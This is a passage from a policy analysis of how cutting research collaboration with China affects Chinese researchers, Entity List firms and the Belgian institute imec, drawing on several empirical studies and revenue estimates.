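The China Initiative is a closer match because it discouraged joint work without restricting access to journals. The US Justice Department launched it in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and announced its end in early 2022. Many cases involved researchers who had failed to disclose Chinese affiliations or income, and some American scientists stopped working with Chinese colleagues to avoid trouble.

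*Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) compares 23,662 researchers in China who depended heavily on American co-authors between 2008 and 2012, and had no European ones, with 17,858 who depended heavily on European co-authors and had no American ones. It follows both groups from 2013 to 2021. After 2018, the output of the group with American co-authors fell by only about 1% relative to the other group's, but its citations fell by 6% and its papers in top journals by about 9%.

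The third of researchers with the most earlier citations lost the most, at 15.9 citations a year, or about 13% of their previous average. The middle third lost 3.3, or about 6%. Losses were also larger in fields that Americans dominated. Materials science and chemical engineering, both important in chipmaking, were among the fields where publications fell most.

These researchers found new co-authors in other countries about as often as they lost American ones, but the replacements had weaker publication records. The damage showed no sign of shrinking by 2021. The loss of papers in top journals was about four times the Americans' share of authorship. For a paper with one American among its four authors, that is equivalent to losing the whole paper rather than a quarter of it. This supports the view that contacts complement one another, since other colleagues couldn't easily replace the Americans.

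The affected researchers became less likely to publish with recent American co-authors, but slightly more likely to publish with those they had known for over five years. SMIC engineers who worked with imec in the 2010s may also have kept some personal contacts there, though imec's confidentiality rules would limit what the engineers could learn from them.

Aghion and colleagues estimate that without the restrictions, Chinese researchers would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 instead of 60,000. They still call the effect on China's total research output "relatively modest", partly because the upward trend continued. An extra 12,000 top papers would not have been modest, but the estimate is rough, scaled up from the researchers in the sample. They also mention a similarly designed study that found a considerably smaller effect.

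### Researchers who only read American papers

A second study appears to contradict the first. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) compared 11,977 researchers in China, some of whom had mostly cited American work and others mostly British work. As relations with the United States worsened after 2016, the productivity of those who had mostly cited American work fell little or not at all.

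The two studies measure different kinds of dependence. Aghion and colleagues selected people who had worked with Americans, while Flynn and colleagues selected people who had cited them. Researchers in China who had only read American papers could keep reading them, so they had little to lose. On this reading, the two results suggest that working with someone provides something their papers don't, which is an assumption behind the case for closing consortia.

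Timing could also explain the difference. Flynn and colleagues' data end in 2019, only a year after the China Initiative began, and the losses found in the other study grew over time. Whichever explanation is right, Flynn and colleagues' result is weak evidence that China can lose joint research without harm.

Flynn and colleagues found clearer damage in the United States. Ethnically Chinese researchers there became 8–11% less productive than their colleagues and 10% more likely to stop publishing. The decline began around 2016, before most of the formal restrictions, and it affected people with no professional ties to China. Flynn and colleagues attribute it mainly to a sense of hostility. If they are right, a government can't limit the harm from a narrow restriction just by drafting it carefully, because researchers also respond to the hostility they sense around it.

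### Companies on the Entity List

Companies are closer to SMIC's situation than university researchers are. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), identified 182 Chinese firms on the US Entity List in a global patent database. It compared those listed between 2013 and 2019 with firms in the same sector that had similar patent records. Listing reduced patent applications by 9.9%, or by 14.0% when adjusted for quality using citations.

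The whole decline came from firms that had previously invented with Americans. Firms without American collaborators filed more patents after they were listed. This is probably the best statistical evidence that losing research partners hurts Chinese companies, but it doesn't isolate that effect. Listing also cuts a firm off from American components and software, and firms that worked with American inventors probably bought more American products too. The period studied includes Huawei's listing but ends just before SMIC's.

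Other studies disagree about the overall effect. Anwar, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Export controls and innovation performance*, found that controls stimulated innovation at listed firms. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* reports more patent applications and higher research spending among companies traded on mainland exchanges. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found no increase in research spending.

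Patent counts are one reason the evidence is unclear. A company may file more patents to impress officials who want self-reliance, and fewer in a country where it no longer expects to sell. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that Chinese applications in the United States fell by 9–40% in fields restricted by US policy, relative to other fields, and suggests that a shrinking American market discouraged innovation. Lost customers, as well as lost knowledge, can therefore reduce foreign filings.

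The kind of restriction also matters. In 2007 the United States restricted exports to China of goods that the Chinese military could use, after dropping 18 of the 77 product categories on its draft list. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. The first group's research spending rose by 49.1% and its patenting by 41.3%. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in related technologies.

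Critics of equipment controls warn about this backlash, but losing a research partner is less likely to cause it. The Entity List cuts firms off from both American goods and American research partners, so its effect on a firm probably depends on how much the firm had relied on each. This would explain why Cao and colleagues found that patenting rose in one group of firms and fell in the other.

More patents don't mean that a company is doing well. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) found that listing reduced revenue by 58% and employment by 33%, but had no significant effect on solvency. Listed firms mostly survived, but as smaller firms they had less money to replace what they lost.

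### What isolation would cost the United States

The country that restricts collaboration also uses foreign research. Esposito (2026), in *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation*, traced 360,419 papers funded by the US National Science Foundation through chains of later citations to the nearest patent. A typical chain had three steps and took eight years. Most of the chains began and ended in the United States, but researchers elsewhere wrote 56.2% of the papers in between.

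Esposito then simulated a closed border by deleting citations between American and foreign work and rerouting each chain along the shortest remaining path to a patent. Deleting half of these citations reduced American innovation productivity by 9%. Deleting all of them, which Esposito calls autarky, reduced it by 50% overall and by 48% in technologies that Congress considers critical, including semiconductors.

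Much of the 48–50% drop follows from how Esposito measures productivity, which is the number of chains ending in American patents divided by the number of American papers in the middle of those chains. Americans now write 54.7% of those middle papers and would have to write all of them under autarky. That alone would cut productivity by about 45% if the number of papers per chain stayed the same. The extra research would be a real burden. But the number of chains ending in American patents fell by only 16%, and by 20% in the critical technologies, so the result doesn't mean that half of American inventions would disappear.

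Autarky means losing Belgium, Taiwan and Japan as well as China, but Western chip policy has kept the first three as partners and tried to bring them closer together. The 9% loss from a half-closed border is therefore more relevant than the 48% loss from autarky, and even 9% is probably too high for a policy that excludes a few Chinese companies from one institute.

### From journal papers to chip processes

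Estimating SMIC's delay from these results requires the doubtful assumption that researchers whose papers receive 6% fewer citations also work 6% more slowly. On that assumption, if engineers become 6–9% less productive, a development project that normally takes 24 months would take 25.5 to 26.4 months (24/0.94 and 24/0.91), a delay of about two months. Using the 13% loss for the most-cited researchers makes the delay nearly four months. These estimates are similar in size to the likely delay at 14 nm without imec.

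The China Initiative was also a milder shock than SMIC's exclusion. The researchers in the sample lost only about 14% of their work with Americans in top journals, while SMIC eventually lost its place at imec entirely. But SMIC did most of its development with its own staff. The researchers had been chosen because they depended heavily on foreign co-authors, so losing all those co-authors would have hurt them far more than losing imec hurt SMIC.

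A chip company can limit the damage through teardowns and hiring, which are little help to a university researcher. But SMIC can't choose an easier version of a node if its customers need the density, while a scientist who loses a collaborator can move to an easier question and still publish. Many of the Chinese researchers seem to have done this, since they wrote nearly as many papers as before.

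The pattern of the losses applies better to advanced logic nodes than their size does. Joint work mattered more than access to papers, new partners were worse than old ones, and the damage was greatest near the frontier. The percentages are a poor guide because none of the studies measured yield or the time a factory took to reach a node.

### What imec gave up in revenue

Imec's revenue grew quickly while its Chinese work shrank. The Economist put it at €678 million in 2020, in an article excerpted in Law in Action's *How to Exclude China from the Global Technology Base*. Revenue passed €1 billion in 2024, according to imec (2025), and reached €1.2 billion in 2025, by imec's own count. The average growth rate was

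(1,200/678)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 12% a year.

Over the previous decade, imec's revenue had doubled, growing about 7% a year, so imec grew faster while it was leaving China than while China was a growing market.

Imec's growth doesn't show that it lost no revenue by leaving. The loss is the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned with Chinese partners, and nobody can observe the second figure. If imec would have earned €1.25 billion in 2025 with them, it gave up €50 million despite its growth. Subsidies, inflation and the boom in AI chips could all have raised its revenue in those years, whatever it did about China.

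The loss could also have been close to zero. Imec had more research options than it could investigate, and if its cleanroom was full, another company may have taken the place of each Chinese partner. Even without a replacement, imec would have saved some of the cost of serving the partner that left, but the remaining members would have had to cover more of imec's fixed costs.

Imec does not appear to have published the share of its revenue that came from China. However, The Economist reported in September 2021 that the largest corporate contributors each supplied no more than 4% of Imec's budget. If budget and revenue were roughly equal, losing any one company would have removed at most €27 million, which is 4% of 2020 revenue. Imec's revenue grew by an average of €104 million a year over the next five years, so it would have made up a loss of that size in about three months. Making up the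 loss of two such partners, say SMIC and Huawei, would have taken about six months.

The 4% figure may not hold for earlier years, when the Chinese work was at its peak, although The Economist describes the spread of funding as part of how imec stays neutral. The figure also doesn't show the combined share from all Chinese customers. Imec earns money from prototyping and chip design services as well as research programmes, and twenty Chinese customers each paying 0.5% of its budget, for example, would have supplied a tenth of it. A share that large seems unlikely for 2020, when imec said it had only "a few engagements" with Chinese companies, but it can't be ruled out for 2016 or 2017.

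### Chinese researchers at imec and KU Leuven

Imec can still host Chinese researchers after losing a member company, since a doctoral student from Shanghai can work there without SMIC being a partner. CEPA counted more than 100 nationalities at imec's headquarters and 800 doctoral students from universities other than KU Leuven, the local university imec grew out of. Neither institution appears to publish how many of its chip researchers are Chinese or whether the number has fallen since 2019, so the effect on talent is even harder to measure than the effect on revenue.

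The few available signs suggest that individual researchers kept coming for a while after the company work declined. In July 2021 The Japan Times reported that imec was still taking part in a scholarship programme for Chinese postdoctoral researchers. *Vlaamse universiteiten en risicovolle Chinese universiteiten* (Vanlouwe, 2024), a written question to the head of the Flemish government, cites a Belgian Royal Military School study that found researchers in Flanders were doing more and more sensitive work with high-risk Chinese universities. The study wasn't limited to chips, and it concerns joint research rather than recruitment, but it suggests that imec's withdrawal did not end Flemish academic ties with China.

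American experience suggests what Leuven could lose if Chinese researchers began to feel unwelcome. Flynn and colleagues used the online CVs of 129,223 doctoral students and found that ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American programmes after 2016, with a larger drop among those from top universities. They estimate that about 5,760 Chinese students in science and engineering stayed away between 2016 and 2019. Most seem to have gone to other English-speaking countries rather than staying in China, so countries that seem more welcoming can gain students when another becomes hostile. Leuven might have attracted some of them, although the study doesn't cover Belgium separately.

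Ethnically Chinese researchers at imec could also become less productive. Those in the United States became 8–11% less productive, but that is a pessimistic comparison because Belgium had nothing like the China Initiative. Belgium did have suspected spies, however. CEPA recounts that the authorities withdrew the residence permit of a Chinese researcher at imec about a decade ago. Van den hove confirmed the case in 2021 and said there had been others, not all involving citizens of one country. Stricter screening may have prevented some theft, and that benefit has to be weighed against any loss of talent.

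For China, losing places abroad could bring some engineers home. Flynn and colleagues found that ethnically Chinese graduates of American universities became 3.6 percentage points less likely to take their first job in the United States. Jobs in other English-speaking countries account for only about a quarter of that drop, so many of the other graduates may have gone to China. If engineers left Leuven for China in the same way, they would bring Chinese factories the know-how that the policy was meant to withhold.

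### What imec can no longer see or steer

Imec also lost insight into Chinese chipmakers' plans. A company that joins a programme or requests a particular experiment reveals something about where it is having trouble. Imec might have learned from SMIC's requests which patterning methods SMIC was pursuing, years before a teardown could reveal them. But SMIC had good reason to hide its plans from an institute full of its competitors' engineers, so imec probably saw only part of them. Imec still seems to have valued this kind of contact after the research stopped, since local media reported that it joined the semiconductor association of Wuxi, a Chinese chipmaking city, in February 2021.

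Closing formal partnerships can also end harmless conversations. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* warns that universities and research institutes in both countries find it increasingly hard to maintain productive contacts without attracting suspicion. The West still has other ways to learn about Chinese research, though. According to ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, technical collaboration between the two countries peaked in 2019, but the United States is still China's largest research partner. Cao and colleagues found that listed firms worked more with inventors from advanced Asian economies, a group that includes Taiwan, Japan and South Korea.

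The loss of influence over China's technical direction is harder to judge. Imec's roadmaps help toolmakers and materials suppliers decide what to develop, and Chinese members would have had some reason to plan around the same technologies. Huawei now follows its own roadmap, but might well have done so anyway, because imec's depends on EUV. SMIC gave up some influence too, but a member that supplies at most 4% of the budget can't do much to steer a shared programme, and access to the results was worth far more to SMIC than that influence.

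Imec had to weigh this against its other partnerships. Techzine noticed that when Van den hove listed imec's global partners in 2024, he named the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Europe, but not China. Many of these partners, already under American pressure over China, might have sent fewer engineers to Leuven or shared less if SMIC's engineers had still been in the same building. None of them seems to have publicly threatened to leave, so the size of that risk is a guess.

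The risk of losing other partners didn't need to be very large to outweigh the Chinese partners' funding. Suppose two Chinese partners supplied 8% of imec's budget, the most allowed under the limit of 4% per company, and the American and Taiwanese partners and ASML together supplied 40%, an invented figure. Keeping the Chinese partners would then have made financial sense only if the chance of losing the others was below 20% (8/40). The real threshold was probably lower, because companies join imec partly to work with one another and with ASML's newest machines. If one of the leaders left, the rest would have less reason to stay.

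Public funding also gave imec a reason to end its Chinese projects. In May 2024 it secured a €2.5 billion package from the EU chip programme, the Flemish government and companies to help pay for a new cleanroom and its NanoIC pilot line. A partner at the 4% limit would have paid about €136 million over five years at the 2020 level, roughly an eighteenth of the package. Imec might have received the package even if it had kept its Chinese projects, but it would have taken a considerable risk for little revenue.

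Imec probably gained more than it lost by siding with its Western and Taiwanese partners. In the longer term, though, taking sides hurts its reputation for neutrality, which matters to those partners too. CEPA's account of imec suggests that Europe could use the institute to defend itself against the Trump administration as well as to hold back China. An American company that took this seriously would have reason to question how secure its own place at imec was, and might decide to keep more of its early research at home.
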